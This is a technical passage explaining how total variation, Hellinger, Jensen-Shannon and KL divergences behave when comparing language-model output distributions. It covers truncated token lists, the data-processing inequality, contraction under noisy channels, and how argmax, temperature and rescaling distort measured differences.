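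A floor for missing tokens also has odd effects. With the −10 floor, a token that the quantised model lists at a probability of 10⁻⁷ (a log-probability of about −16) adds more to the KL than a token that has dropped off the list.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) uses JS instead of KL for this reason. The paper trains reasoning models by reinforcement learning. To find out which steps of a solution matter, its method restarts from an intermediate point, generates alternative continuations and compares their success. This works best when the restart comes just before a step that changes the model's expected answer. To find such a step, the method appends a phrase such as "So the final answer is" at up to 16 line breaks in each solution, records the probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens, and computes the JS between successive distributions. It then restarts just before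 the step with the largest JS.

JS doesn't require choosing one reading as the reference, and it puts all steps on one bounded scale. KL is infinite when a token in the earlier reading is missing from the later one, so with 20-token lists one unlikely token could decide which step ranks first. JS also bounds the change in the probability of the correct answer's first token, because TV is at most √(2 JS) with JS in nats. For example, if JS is 0.005 nats, no token's probability changed by more than 0.10.

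The method still needs a rule for missing tokens. When a token appears in only one of the two lists, the method assigns it half the smallest probability in the other list, then rescales. This makes almost no difference for a confident model, whose twentieth token may have a probability of 10⁻⁶, but it matters a great deal when the lists are flat. For example, two readings that are each uniform over 20 tokens, with no token in common, have a true JS of 1 bit, but the method gives only 0.08 bits.

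With OLMo-3-7B, the JS method averaged 23.3% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 20.7% for the better of two simpler ways of choosing where to restart. The paper's ablations vary the number of restarts, the update rule, the length of the probe and the size of the model, but they do not replace JS with KL, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the choice of divergence.

*I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) also computes JS on truncated lists, setting the probabilities of missing tokens to zero, to detect instability in a model's reasoning. Adding 10⁻¹² inside the logarithms did not change its results. *AdaSD* (2025), a method for speculative decoding, compares the drafter with the target by Jensen-Shannon distance because KL is asymmetric and has no upper limit.

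### A margin of error for the mean

A fixed range also makes it possible to say how far a measured mean could be from the true one. Suppose that the n probes are independent draws from the inputs of interest, such as users' messages, and that each probe's value lies between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sample mean is then within

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 probes and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the margin is √(3.69/2,000) ≈ 0.043. A margin of 0.01 takes about 18,400 probes. The formula holds for TV, H², JS and the two square roots alike, without any assumption about how the values are spread. It does not cover hand-picked probes, and it requires the exact predictive distributions, since sampled answers add noise of their own.

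Hoeffding's margin is often wider than necessary, because it is the same whether the values fill the whole range or cluster around 0.02. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) describes an alternative that uses the sample's standard deviation, s. In Maurer and Pontil's version the margin is

√(2s² ln(4/δ)/n) + 7 ln(4/δ)/(3(n − 1))

With s = 0.05 and 1,000 probes, the margin is about 0.015. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) proves that, in large samples, no interval valid for every distribution on the range 0 to 1 can be narrower to first order than Gaffke's interval. In the example, the large-sample margin of Gaffke's interval would be about 0.003.

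Nothing comparable exists for mean KL without further assumptions. Bahadur and Savage showed in 1956 that if the values have no known limit, a confidence interval for the mean that is valid for every distribution has infinite expected length (presented in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). KL is never negative, but that doesn't give an upper limit on its mean. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) notes that the Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds need more than non-negativity, such as a known range or variance, or a condition on the tail.

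*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) gives the example of an event with probability τ and value v/τ, which adds v to the mean however small τ is, though a sample may never contain it. Suppose that 0.3% of messages are of a type that the candidate model handles very differently from the reference. About 5% of random samples of 1,000 messages contain none of them. Missing them lowers the mean TV by at most about 0.003, because TV never exceeds 1. If KL is 13.1 nats on each, missing them lowers the mean KL by about 0.039 nats, and by more if KL is larger.

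If we clip q so that no value is below 10⁻⁷, KL can't exceed 16.1 nats. Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 probes is then 0.69 nats, about 40 times the mean of 0.018 in the earlier example. A lower limit on mean KL is easier to obtain. We can cap each probe's KL at 1 nat and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the capped values, because their mean is never above the uncapped mean.

### Saturation

The price of a maximum is that very different situations can all score close to it. Let one model predict (1 − a, a) and the other (a, 1 − a), so that they confidently favour opposite answers:

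| a | TV | H² | JS (bits) | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.801 | 0.919 | 4.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.937 | 0.989 | 6.9 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 13.8 |
| 10⁻¹² | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 27.6 |

H² approaches its maximum most slowly, but by the last row it too has no room left to increase. Once two distributions stop overlapping, all three measures equal exactly 1.

Saturation also affects single answers. Suppose the reference gives an answer 1% of the time, and a candidate's probability for it falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹². TV stays at 0.0100, JS rises from 0.00501 to 0.00502 bits, and H² rises from 0.0049 to 0.0050, while KL from the reference to the candidate rises from 0.082 to 0.220 nats.

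For some purposes, that rise is what matters. A compression program that uses a model's probabilities needs about log₂(1/q) bits to store an answer, which is 20 bits if q is 10⁻⁶ and 40 bits if it is 10⁻¹². If the answers actually follow p, the average number of extra bits is KL(p‖q). Likewise, the candidate's expected log-loss on answers drawn from the reference exceeds the reference's own by exactly the KL.

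A small value of a bounded measure does not limit KL. Polyanskiy and Wu show that KL has no upper limit for a given H². A small KL does limit TV, which is at most √(1 − e^(−KL)) with KL in nats, a bound that Sason and Verdú also list. For example, if KL is 0.01 nats, TV is at most 0.10.

KL can also help detect changes in rare but dangerous answers, if it is taken in the right direction. If an old model gives a dangerous answer with probability 10⁻⁹ and its replacement gives it with probability 10⁻³, TV is only 0.001. KL from the new model to the old is 0.0128 nats, but KL from the old to the new is 0.0010, because it weights the answer by its tiny probability under the old model. If the answer is rare under both models, KL is small in both directions. For probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹², the larger value is 0.000013 nats. Anyone who knows in advance which answer is dangerous should report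 the ratio of its probabilities separately.

### Which versions obey the triangle inequality

TV, H and √JS obey the triangle inequality, so the distance between two models is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. H² and JS can violate it. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question, model A is certain of "no", B gives each answer 50%, and C is certain of "yes". Under both H² and JS, the divergence between A and C exceeds the sum of the divergences from A to B and from B to C. *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) uses the same three distributions to test generalised versions of JS.

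| Measure | A to B | B to C | Sum | A to C | Obeys it here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1 | yes |
| H | 0.541 | 0.541 | 1.082 | 1 | yes |
| √JS | 0.558 | 0.558 | 1.116 | 1 | yes |
| H² | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.586 | 1 | no |
| JS | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.623 | 1 | no |

KL also violates the triangle inequality. If models A, B and C give "yes" probabilities of 1%, 50% and 99%, the KL divergence is 0.92 bits from A to B and 2.33 bits from B to C, but 6.50 bits from A to C, which is more than the other two combined.

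The triangle inequality is harder to prove for √JS than for the other two. Endres and Schindelin (2003) introduced a metric closely related to JS in *A new metric for probability distributions*, and *ELKI* (2019), a data-analysis library, cites their proof for its √JS distance function. Small changes to the definition of JS can break the inequality. *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025) considers a variant that replaces the midpoint (p + q)/2 with a normalised geometric mean. For three yes-or-no distributions, the square root of this variant gives a direct distance of 1.03 between two of them, but the two steps through the third add up to only 0.84.

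The triangle inequality matters most in clustering. An engineer might want to group hundreds of fine-tuned models by behaviour, and many clustering algorithms save time by using distances they have already computed to avoid computing others. If TV is 0.1 between models A and B and 0.8 between A and C, it must be at least 0.7 between B and C, so a search for B's nearest neighbour can skip C once it has found a model closer than that. With JS, this shortcut can skip the true nearest neighbour. In the three-model example, it would put the JS between B and C at 1 − 0.311 = 0.689 or more, but the actual value is 0.311. Some methods work with any table of dissimilarities, including agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups. Even then, two models that are each close to a third under JS or H² can be further apart than the sum of their divergences from it.

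The triangle inequality holds for H but not for H², so adding the H² values of successive updates doesn't bound the total change. Suppose a company updates a model ten times, and H² between consecutive versions is 0.001 on some prompt each time. H is then about 0.0316 per update, so the first and last versions can be up to 0.316 apart in H, or 0.1 in H². That is ten times the sum of the H² values, 0.01. Ten small steps in the same direction come close to this limit, giving an H² of about 0.098. When the comparison covers a whole probe set, the engineer must also decide whether to take the root before or after averaging, because the two orders give different numbers.

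## Why can processing the outputs never move two models further apart?

Engineers often process two models' outputs before comparing them. They might merge 1,000 image labels into ten broad categories, have a grader mark each reply as a refusal or not, or add random noise to protect users' privacy. Each of these steps is a *channel*, a fixed and possibly random rule that turns one answer into another and doesn't depend on which model produced it. No channel can increase TV, H² or JS, a result called the data-processing inequality.

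The guessing game makes it plausible that processing the outputs can't move two models further apart. Suppose one player sees the answer and another sees only the channel's output. The first player can always put the answer through the channel and then guess as the second player would, so the second player's best success rate is never higher. The best success rate is (1 + TV)/2, so the channel can't increase TV. A single proof covers TV, H² and JS, because all three have the same form.

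Total variation (TV), squared Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon are *f*-divergences, so each answer contributes q f(p/q) to the total, where p and q are the two models' probabilities for that answer, f is convex and f(1) = 0. For TV, f(x) = ½|x − 1|, so the contribution is ½|p − q|. KL is also an *f*-divergence, so processing the outputs can't increase it either.

### The proof

Start with a channel that merges two answers into one. The merged answer has probability p₁ + p₂ under one model and q₁ + q₂ under the other. Its ratio is a weighted average of the two old ratios:

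(p₁ + p₂)/(q₁ + q₂) = w(p₁/q₁) + (1 − w)(p₂/q₂), where w = q₁/(q₁ + q₂)

By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of a weighted average is never more than the weighted average of the function's values. Applying this to f and multiplying both sides by q₁ + q₂ gives

(q₁ + q₂) f((p₁ + p₂)/(q₁ + q₂)) ≤ q₁ f(p₁/q₁) + q₂ f(p₂/q₂)

The left side is the merged answer's contribution to the divergence, and the right side is what the two separate answers contributed together. The terms for the other answers don't change, so the total can't rise. Larger groups can be merged by repeating this step.

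Any channel, including one that adds random noise, turns answer x into output y with some probability K(y|x). Polyanskiy and Wu treat this as two steps. The first splits each answer x into pairs (x, y) in the same proportions for both models, so one model produces a pair with probability p(x)K(y|x) and the other with probability q(x)K(y|x). The ratio of these probabilities is still p(x)/q(x), and for each x the factors K(y|x) add up to 1, so the divergence between the two distributions over pairs is the same as the original one. The second step drops x, which merges all pairs that have the same y, and merging can't increase the divergence.

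If q gives an answer zero probability, the ratio is infinite and Jensen's inequality doesn't apply directly. Polyanskiy and Wu handle this case with a straight line that touches f from below.

Renaming the answers one-to-one leaves every *f*-divergence unchanged, because neither the renaming nor its reversal can increase it. Merging all the answers into one gives both models the distribution (1), so the divergence becomes f(1) = 0. Since merging can't increase the divergence, it must have been at least 0 before, which proves that no *f*-divergence is ever negative.

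Makur and Zheng (2015), in *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences*, credit the general inequality to Csiszár and note that others, including Jacob Ziv and Moshe Zakai, proved it independently.

### What a merge loses

Suppose two image classifiers give these probabilities for one photograph:

| Label | Classifier 1 (p) | Classifier 2 (q) | Ratio p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 |
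| Siamese | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Beagle | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2 |
| Poodle | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Merging the breeds into "cat" and "dog" gives (0.60, 0.40) and (0.50, 0.50), the worked pair from the start, in reverse order. Other merges lose much less:

| Labels after merging | TV | H² | JS (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.35 | 0.0730 | 0.1032 |
| Tabby or beagle; Siamese; poodle | 0.35 | 0.0730 | 0.1032 |
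| Tabby or beagle; Siamese or poodle | 0.35 | 0.0634 | 0.0905 |
| Cat; dog | 0.10 | 0.0051 | 0.0073 |

Pooling "tabby" with "beagle" leaves the divergences unchanged because both labels have a ratio of 2. In the guessing game, either label has a 2/3 probability of having come from classifier 1, so knowing which one it was wouldn't help the player. "Siamese" and "poodle" are both evidence for classifier 2, but "poodle" is stronger evidence. Pooling them hides that difference and lowers H² and JS by about 12 or 13%.

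TV doesn't fall, because the best guess is still classifier 2 for both labels, and TV depends only on how often the best guess is right. Its function f is straight on either side of x = 1, so Jensen's inequality is an equality whenever all the merged ratios are on the same side. Merging all the answers that p favours into one group, and all the others into a second, therefore always preserves TV. Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* to replace a channel with many outputs by one with only two. The right two groups depend on the pair of distributions, though. "Cat" and "dog" mix ratios on both sides of 1, so most of the differences cancel.

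Makur and Zheng state that a channel leaves an *f*-divergence unchanged if and only if its output is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that it keeps everything in the answer that helps to tell p from q. For a merge, this means that all answers in a group have the same ratio of p to q. The "if" part holds for every *f*-divergence, but the "only if" part requires f to have no straight stretches. H², JS and KL meet this requirement, while the third row of the table is a counterexample to the "only if" part for TV.

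Before the merge, TV is the largest difference in probability over all sets of breeds, including "tabby or beagle". Afterwards, only "cat" and "dog" are left, so the largest difference cannot grow. *Information Processing Equalities and the Information–Risk Bridge* (Williamson and Cranko, 2024) develops this idea into an equality. In its framework, the divergence between the processed outputs equals a different, channel-dependent measure of the original outputs.

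### Coarse comparisons give lower bounds

TV, H² or JS computed on coarsened outputs is a lower bound on its value for the full outputs. If the classifiers differ by 0.10 on cats and dogs, they differ by at least 0.10 on breeds. The difference on breeds can be larger, as with a model that always answers "tabby" and one that always answers "Siamese", which have a TV of 0 on cats and dogs but 1 on breeds.

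The same goes for a grader. Suppose that one model never refuses a certain prompt and another refuses it 10% of the time, according to a program that reads the replies. Then the two distributions over whole replies have a TV of at least 0.10, an H² of at least 0.051 and a JS of at least 0.052 bits. We don't need to list all the possible replies to know this. The grader's mistakes can hide a difference but can't create one, provided that it would treat the same reply in the same way whichever model wrote it. A human grader who can see the models' names may not meet this condition. Refusal rates estimated from a sample of replies also have sampling error, which the inequality doesn't remove.

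Truncated token lists still give valid lower bounds on a divergence. Suppose two services each return their 20 most likely next tokens, and 18 tokens appear on both lists. We can keep those 18 and pool all other tokens into "other", whose probability under each model is whatever remains. Any divergence computed on these 19 outcomes is a lower bound on the true one. For TV, we can also bound the true value from above. If "other" has probability a under the first model and b under the second, the true TV exceeds the computed value by at most min(a, b). With a = 0.03 and b = 0.05, the difference is at most 0.03. If the lists share no tokens, everything goes into "other" and the lower bound is 0, which is valid but uninformative.

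When two models output continuous distributions, such as forecasts of a house price, an engineer can divide the range into bins and compare the bins' probabilities. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that the true *f*-divergence is the least upper bound of the values obtained from all such finite groupings. Binning therefore never overestimates the divergence, and splitting bins never lowers the computed value.

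The inequality covers only rules that act on one answer at a time. Taking the argmax, changing the temperature and renormalising a truncated list all act on the whole predictive distribution, so they can increase a divergence.

### Euclidean distance can grow

The straight-line distance between two lists of probabilities, √Σ(p − q)², doesn't obey the data-processing inequality, because merging answers can increase it. For p = (½, ½, 0, 0) and q = (0, 0, ½, ½), the four differences are each ½ in size, so the distance is √(4 × ¼) = 1. Merging the first two answers into one and the last two into another gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. TV is 1 both before and after merging.

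Euclidean distance can grow when answers are merged because it squares the differences. Two differences of ½ contribute ¼ each to the sum of squares, but merging them into a single difference of 1 contributes 1. Euclidean distance therefore depends on how finely the answers are divided. Two language models that each spread their probability evenly over 1,000 tokens, with no token in common, have a Euclidean distance of only 0.045, although you can always tell from a single token which model produced it. This problem doesn't arise with only two possible answers, because Euclidean distance is then √2 times TV.

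Other measures besides Euclidean distance also violate the inequality. Polyanskiy and Wu cite a theorem that, among measures that add up one term per answer over a finite list of answers, only *f*-divergences obey it. Any increasing function of an *f*-divergence also obeys it, so the Hellinger distance and the Jensen-Shannon distance do too. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues includes a measure equal to half the norm of the difference between two outputs. This measure obeys the inequality if the norm is the sum of absolute values, but not if it is Euclidean.

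### How much noise removes

The inequality guarantees only that a channel doesn't increase a divergence. The channel's *contraction coefficient* measures how much of the divergence can remain. It is the largest possible ratio of the divergence after the channel to the divergence before it, over all pairs of distributions whose divergence is positive and finite. A coefficient of 1 means that some pairs keep all of their divergence, or almost all of it.

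Merges have a coefficient of 1 as long as at least two groups remain, because two models may be certain of answers in different groups. How much a merge reduces the divergence therefore depends on the pair of models, as in the table of breeds. Random noise, by contrast, can guarantee a reduction for every pair.

For TV, Roland Dobrushin found a simple formula in 1956, although Makur and Zheng note that Wolfgang Doeblin and Andrey Markov may deserve part of the credit. Each possible input x gives the channel an output distribution K(·|x). The contraction coefficient is the largest TV between any two of these:

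η = max TV(K(·|x), K(·|x′)), over all pairs of inputs x and x′

The coefficient can't be smaller than η, because one model may be certain of x and the other of x′. To show that it can't be larger, we can draw the two models' answers in the linked way, so that they differ with probability TV(p, q). When the answers are the same, the channel gives them the same output distribution. When they differ, their output distributions are at most η apart. Averaged over the draws, the output distributions are therefore at most η × TV(p, q) apart.

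A channel that flips a yes-or-no label 10% of the time turns "yes" into (0.9, 0.1) and "no" into (0.1, 0.9), so η = 0.8. A "yes" probability of p becomes 0.1 + 0.8p, so with two labels, the TV between any two predictions shrinks to exactly 0.8 of its value. For a flip rate of δ, the factor is |1 − 2δ|.

H² shrinks faster. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) reports that KL, H² and the χ² divergence, Σ(p − q)²/q, all have the same contraction coefficient on any given channel. For a label flip with probability δ, the coefficient is (1 − 2δ)², or 0.64 when δ is 10%.

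JS obeys the same squared rule, which follows from two of their results. A channel maps the midpoint m of two distributions p and q to the midpoint of their outputs, so the KL from p to m and the KL from q to m each shrink to at most 0.64 of their values. JS is the average of the two, so it also shrinks to at most 0.64 of its value. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that no *f*-divergence whose f is smooth and curved at x = 1 has a smaller coefficient than χ². JS is one of these divergences, so its coefficient is exactly 0.64 here and equals that of KL on every channel.

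These coefficients are worst cases. The share that a 10% flip actually leaves depends on the pair:

| "Yes" probabilities of the two models | TV kept | H² kept | JS kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 and 0.60 (the spam filters) | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 0 and 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

In the last row, one model never refuses and the other refuses 10% of the time. After the flip, a single refusal no longer identifies the model, because the first model also seems to refuse 10% of the time, and the second 18%. A player who wants to be right 99% of the time now needs about 400 answers instead of 38. TV doesn't show this increase, because it keeps 80% of its value in every row.

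The squared rule applies to blended models. Suppose one service sends 90% of its requests to model A and 10% to model B, and another does the reverse. The TV between the two services is exactly 0.8 times the TV between A and B. Polyanskiy and Wu's textbook shows that the Jensen-Shannon distance between the services is at most 0.8 times the distance between A and B. The JS divergence is the square of that distance, so it is at most 0.64 times its value for A and B.

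### One number that limits every measure

Polyanskiy and Wu's survey also gives a theorem that, on any channel, no *f*-divergence has a larger contraction coefficient than TV. Their textbook sketches why this holds. Sums of functions with a single corner, like |x − c|, can approximate any convex f, and each of these functions gives a divergence that contracts at least as much as TV. So Dobrushin's formula, which takes the largest TV between two rows of the channel's probability table, also gives an upper bound on the share of any *f*-divergence that can remain after processing.

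The limit is sometimes exact. Suppose a logging system loses 10% of the answers at random and records "missing" instead. The ratio between the two models' probabilities stays the same for each surviving answer, and "missing" is equally likely under both models, so it contributes nothing to the divergence. Makur and Zheng point out that every *f*-divergence then shrinks to exactly 0.9 of its value. Losing 10% of the labels reduces H² by 10%, while flipping 10% of them reduces it by at least 36%, because nobody can tell which labels were flipped.

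A similar rule holds for H², JS and KL, which share one coefficient. Let h be the largest H², normalised to run from 0 to 1, between any two rows of the channel's table. The coefficient then lies between h and 1 − (1 − h)², and it equals the upper bound when the channel has two inputs and two outputs. For the 10% flip, the two rows overlap by 2√0.09 = 0.6, so h = 0.4 and the coefficient is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 again.

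This allows a correction for a grader with known error rates. Suppose the grader marks 5% of normal replies as refusals and misses 20% of real refusals, whichever model wrote them. TV on the refusal label shrinks to 1 − 0.05 − 0.20 = 0.75 of its true value, so if the measured refusal rates differ by six percentage points, the true rates differ by eight. For H², JS and KL, Makur and Zheng's formula for two-label channels gives a coefficient of 0.60, so the true divergence on the label is at least 1/0.60, or about 1.7, times the measured one.

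The rule that KL, χ² and H² share a coefficient extends to other *f*-divergences, but only if f is *operator convex*, a stronger kind of convexity defined with matrices. In their paper on private mechanisms, Grosse and colleagues state the rule too broadly, for every twice-differentiable convex f. For example, ½|x − 1| with its corner slightly rounded is convex and twice differentiable, but its coefficient for the 10% flip is close to 0.8 rather than 0.64.

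### Private channels

Some organisations add noise to each person's data before collecting it, so that no single record reveals much. The usual standard is *local differential privacy*, which a channel meets at level ε if changing the input never multiplies the probability of any output by more than e^ε. The 10% flip meets it at ε = ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

*Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* (Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier results on how such channels contract. The coefficient is at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) for TV, and at most the square of that for KL, χ² and H². With e^ε = 9, these limits are 0.8 and 0.64. The simple flip reaches both, so it contracts as little as the standard allows. JS has the same coefficient as KL, so the squared limit applies to it too.

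These limits fail for a channel that never turns some input into some output, because the ratio of probabilities is infinite. Grosse and colleagues give an example with four possible inputs and four outputs. Each input leads to three of the outputs with probability 1/3 each and never to the fourth, which is different for each input. Under local differential privacy, this channel counts as no more private than publishing the data. Yet any two rows of its table are 1/3 apart in TV, so by Dobrushin's formula the channel removes at least two thirds of any TV between input distributions.

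Their two 2026 papers use a weaker standard, *pointwise maximal leakage*, which limits how much seeing an output can improve an adversary's best guess about the input. They require the limit, a factor of e^ε, only for populations in which each of the N possible inputs has a probability of at least c. The coefficient for TV is then at most

(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε(1 − Nc) + 1)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Setting c = 0 recovers the limit for local differential privacy. Although the guarantee covers only some populations, the limit on TV holds for every pair of distributions. It is also tight, since for any given ε and c some channel reaches it.

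For the four-output channel, e^ε is 1/(3c). At c = 0.25, where the only permitted population is the uniform one, the formula gives 1/3, which is the true coefficient. At c = 0.1 it gives the weaker bound 0.78. Anyone who has the channel's full table can compute the coefficient directly, so the formula is mainly useful when the privacy guarantee is the only published fact about the channel.

The later paper also limits other divergences when both input distributions give every answer a probability of at least c. The KL between the outputs is then at most a constant times the square of the TV between the inputs, and the number of privatised answers a tester needs to tell the two distributions apart is proportional to 1/(η² × TV²), where η is the limit from the formula. For many private channels η is 1, and privacy increases the number of answers needed by at most a constant factor. The condition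 on c excludes pairs like the one in which one model never refuses, where the 10% flip had the largest effect.

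## Which common processing steps can increase the measured difference?

Picking the most probable answer (the argmax), changing the temperature, or dropping some answers and rescaling the rest can each make two models look further apart. The data-processing inequality doesn't cover these steps because they act on a model's whole list of probabilities.

The data-processing inequality covers a step when you could apply that step to a single sampled answer without knowing which model produced it. Taking the argmax fails this test. Suppose one model gives "yes" and "no" probabilities of (0.51, 0.49) and another gives (0.49, 0.51). To turn sampled answers into hard predictions, we would have to change every "no" to "yes" for the first model and every "yes" to "no" for the second, so no single rule works for both.

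| Step | Distributions before | Distributions after | TV | H² | JS (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.02 → 1 | 0.0002 → 1 | 0.0003 → 1 |
| Temperature 0.1 | (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) | (0.60, 0.40) and (0.40, 0.60) | 0.02 → 0.20 | 0.0002 → 0.020 | 0.0003 → 0.028 |
| Dropping the third answer | (0.10, 0.05, 0.85) and (0.05, 0.10, 0.85) | (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67) | 0.05 → 0.33 | 0.009 → 0.057 | 0.012 → 0.082 |

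### Argmax and temperature

A temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two answers, this divides the log-odds by T. In the example the log-odds are 0.04 and −0.04, so a temperature of 0.1 turns them into 0.4 and −0.4. At a temperature of 0.01, TV is 0.96, and as T approaches 0 the result approaches that of taking the argmax.

A temperature above 1 can also increase the measured difference. If two models assign "yes" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 on a yes/no question, TV is about 0.01. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 0.909 and 0.990, and TV rises to 0.08.

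The larger number may be correct. If a product always shows the most probable answer, its users would get "yes" from one of the models in the table and "no" from the other every time, so the TV for that product is 1. For a product that samples at temperature 1, the TV is 0.02. The comparison should use the distribution from which the product draws its answers, and the report should state the temperature.

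*Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares language models before and after reinforcement learning by computing JS on distributions with the same top-*p* truncation that the models used to generate text. Top-*p* sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities reach a threshold, then rescales them. This can exaggerate a small difference. With a threshold of 0.9, a model that gives two tokens probabilities of (0.901, 0.099) keeps only the first, while a model with (0.899, 0.101) keeps both, so TV rises from 0.002 to 0.101. The paper therefore also checks its results against estimates of the full distributions.

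### Dropping answers and rescaling the rest

In the last row of the table, both models give the first two answers a total probability of 0.15. Rescaling divides those answers' probabilities by 0.15, which multiplies TV, H² and JS by 1/0.15, or about 6.7. More generally, if the two models give the kept answers total probabilities of a and b, the rescaled TV is at most the original TV divided by the larger of a and b. Rescaling can therefore increase TV only slightly when at least one model puts almost all its probability on the kept answers.

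Rescaling can also hide a difference. If one model predicts (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and another predicts (0.20, 0.10, 0.70), TV is 0.60. If we drop the third answer and rescale, both predictions become (0.67, 0.33) and TV is 0.

In the guessing game, the rescaled value describes a player who sees only rounds in which the answer was one of those kept. In the last row of the table, that player names the right model 67% of the time but sees only 15% of rounds. Over all rounds, the best player is right 52.5% of the time. Anyone who reports a rescaled divergence should therefore also report the total probability each model gave the kept answers.

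Pooling the dropped answers into an "other" bin avoids the problem, because merging answers can't increase a divergence. In the last row of the table, pooling leaves TV at 0.05.

### Multiple-choice letters

The usual way to score a language model on a multiple-choice test is to take the next-token probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescale them to add up to 1. This leaves the probability of all other tokens, such as "The" or a line break, out of the comparison.

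Rescaling to valid answers can discard much of a model's probability. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) studies which numbers language models choose when asked to pick one from a range. In one check, Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, put only 15% of its probability on valid answers between 1 and 30. After rescaling, the TV between its choices and a uniform distribution was 0.71. Counting invalid replies as a separate answer would raise that TV to at least 0.85, because a uniform choice from 1 to 30 is never invalid. But if two models each put 15% on valid answers, rescaling could increase the TV between them from 0.02 to 0.13.

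A longer token list doesn't solve this. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) retrieved the 200 most likely next tokens for each question. The list contained every valid label for 99.3% of examples in MNLI, a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, and for 78.6% in MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options. But the missing letters had negligible probability, and the paper concludes that rescaling to the valid labels had a larger effect than cutting off the list. A five-way comparison of "A", "B", "C", "D" and "other" needs no more data than the usual scoring.

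### Top-k token lists

Researchers who compare next-token distributions often rescale in the same way. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) made 2,000 factual edits to Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They then measured how far its predictions had moved on prompts that had nothing to do with the edits. For each prompt they took the K most likely tokens of the original model and of the edited one, merged the two sets, and rescaled both models' probabilities over the merged set:

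| | Prompts worded like an edit | Prompts worded differently |
|---|---|---|
| Mean TV, K = 20 | 0.561 | 0.493 |
| Mean TV, K = 50 | 0.565 | 0.499 |
| Mean TV, K = 100 | 0.568 | 0.502 |
| Share of changed hard predictions | 0.566 | 0.493 |

Predictions changed more on prompts that shared an edit's wording. The gap of about 0.07 is roughly ten times the effect of changing K, so rescaling is unlikely to have produced it. The TV between the full distributions may still differ from 0.568, because tokens outside the top 100 could have held some probability.

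Rescaling each list separately is riskier. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* rescales each step's top-k list to add up to 1, then sets the missing tokens to zero. Suppose two models spread their probability over the same 40 tokens. One gives each of the first 20 tokens 0.0251 and each of the others 0.0249, and the other model does the reverse. TV is 0.004, but the two top-20 lists have no token in common, so after separate rescaling both TV and JS are 1. Merging the two lists first, as Rizwan and colleagues did, gives the correct 0.004, but it requires each model's probabilities for the tokens in the other's list.

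Applying softmax to stored top-k log-probabilities rescales them, which is easy to miss in code. *Know Thy Reasoner* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) does this before computing JS between the openings of several attempts at the same mathematics problem, to pick out the attempts that differ most. It computes JS at the positions where the attempts had diverged most, and gives more weight to positions where the two leading tokens were close in probability. At such positions the model's distribution is often flat and the top-k list holds less of its probability, so rescaling probably exaggerates JS most at the positions the method weights most heavily.

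*LESS Is More* (2026) instead keeps the top-K tokens of both predictions and combines all remaining probability into one "other" bin before computing JS, so the result is never larger than the true JS. The method is for diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over many steps. It compares the model's predictions for a position at two successive steps to decide whether that position has settled.

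Combining the tail tokens into one bin lowers the measured divergence very little in practice. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared language models with compressed copies of themselves, keeping the original model's top 64 tokens and putting the rest in one bin. The median ratio of the full-vocabulary value to the binned value was 1.001 for mean TV and 1.003 for mean KL.

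### How far apart models must be for the label to flip

The argmax can turn a TV of 0.02 into 1 only when the original prediction was nearly tied. Let γ be a model's margin, the gap between its highest and second-highest probabilities. If another model has a different hard prediction on the same input, then

TV ≥ γ/2

To see why, let i be the first model's top answer and j the second model's. The first model gives i at least γ more probability than j, and the second gives j at least as much as i. Moving from the first distribution to the second therefore lowers i's probability and raises j's by at least γ in total. The absolute differences sum to at least γ, and TV is half that sum, so TV ≥ γ/2. If the second model has a margin γ′, the same argument gives TV ≥ (γ + γ′)/2. The pair in the table has two margins of 0.02 and a TV of exactly 0.02, the smallest possible for two models with these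 margins and different top answers.

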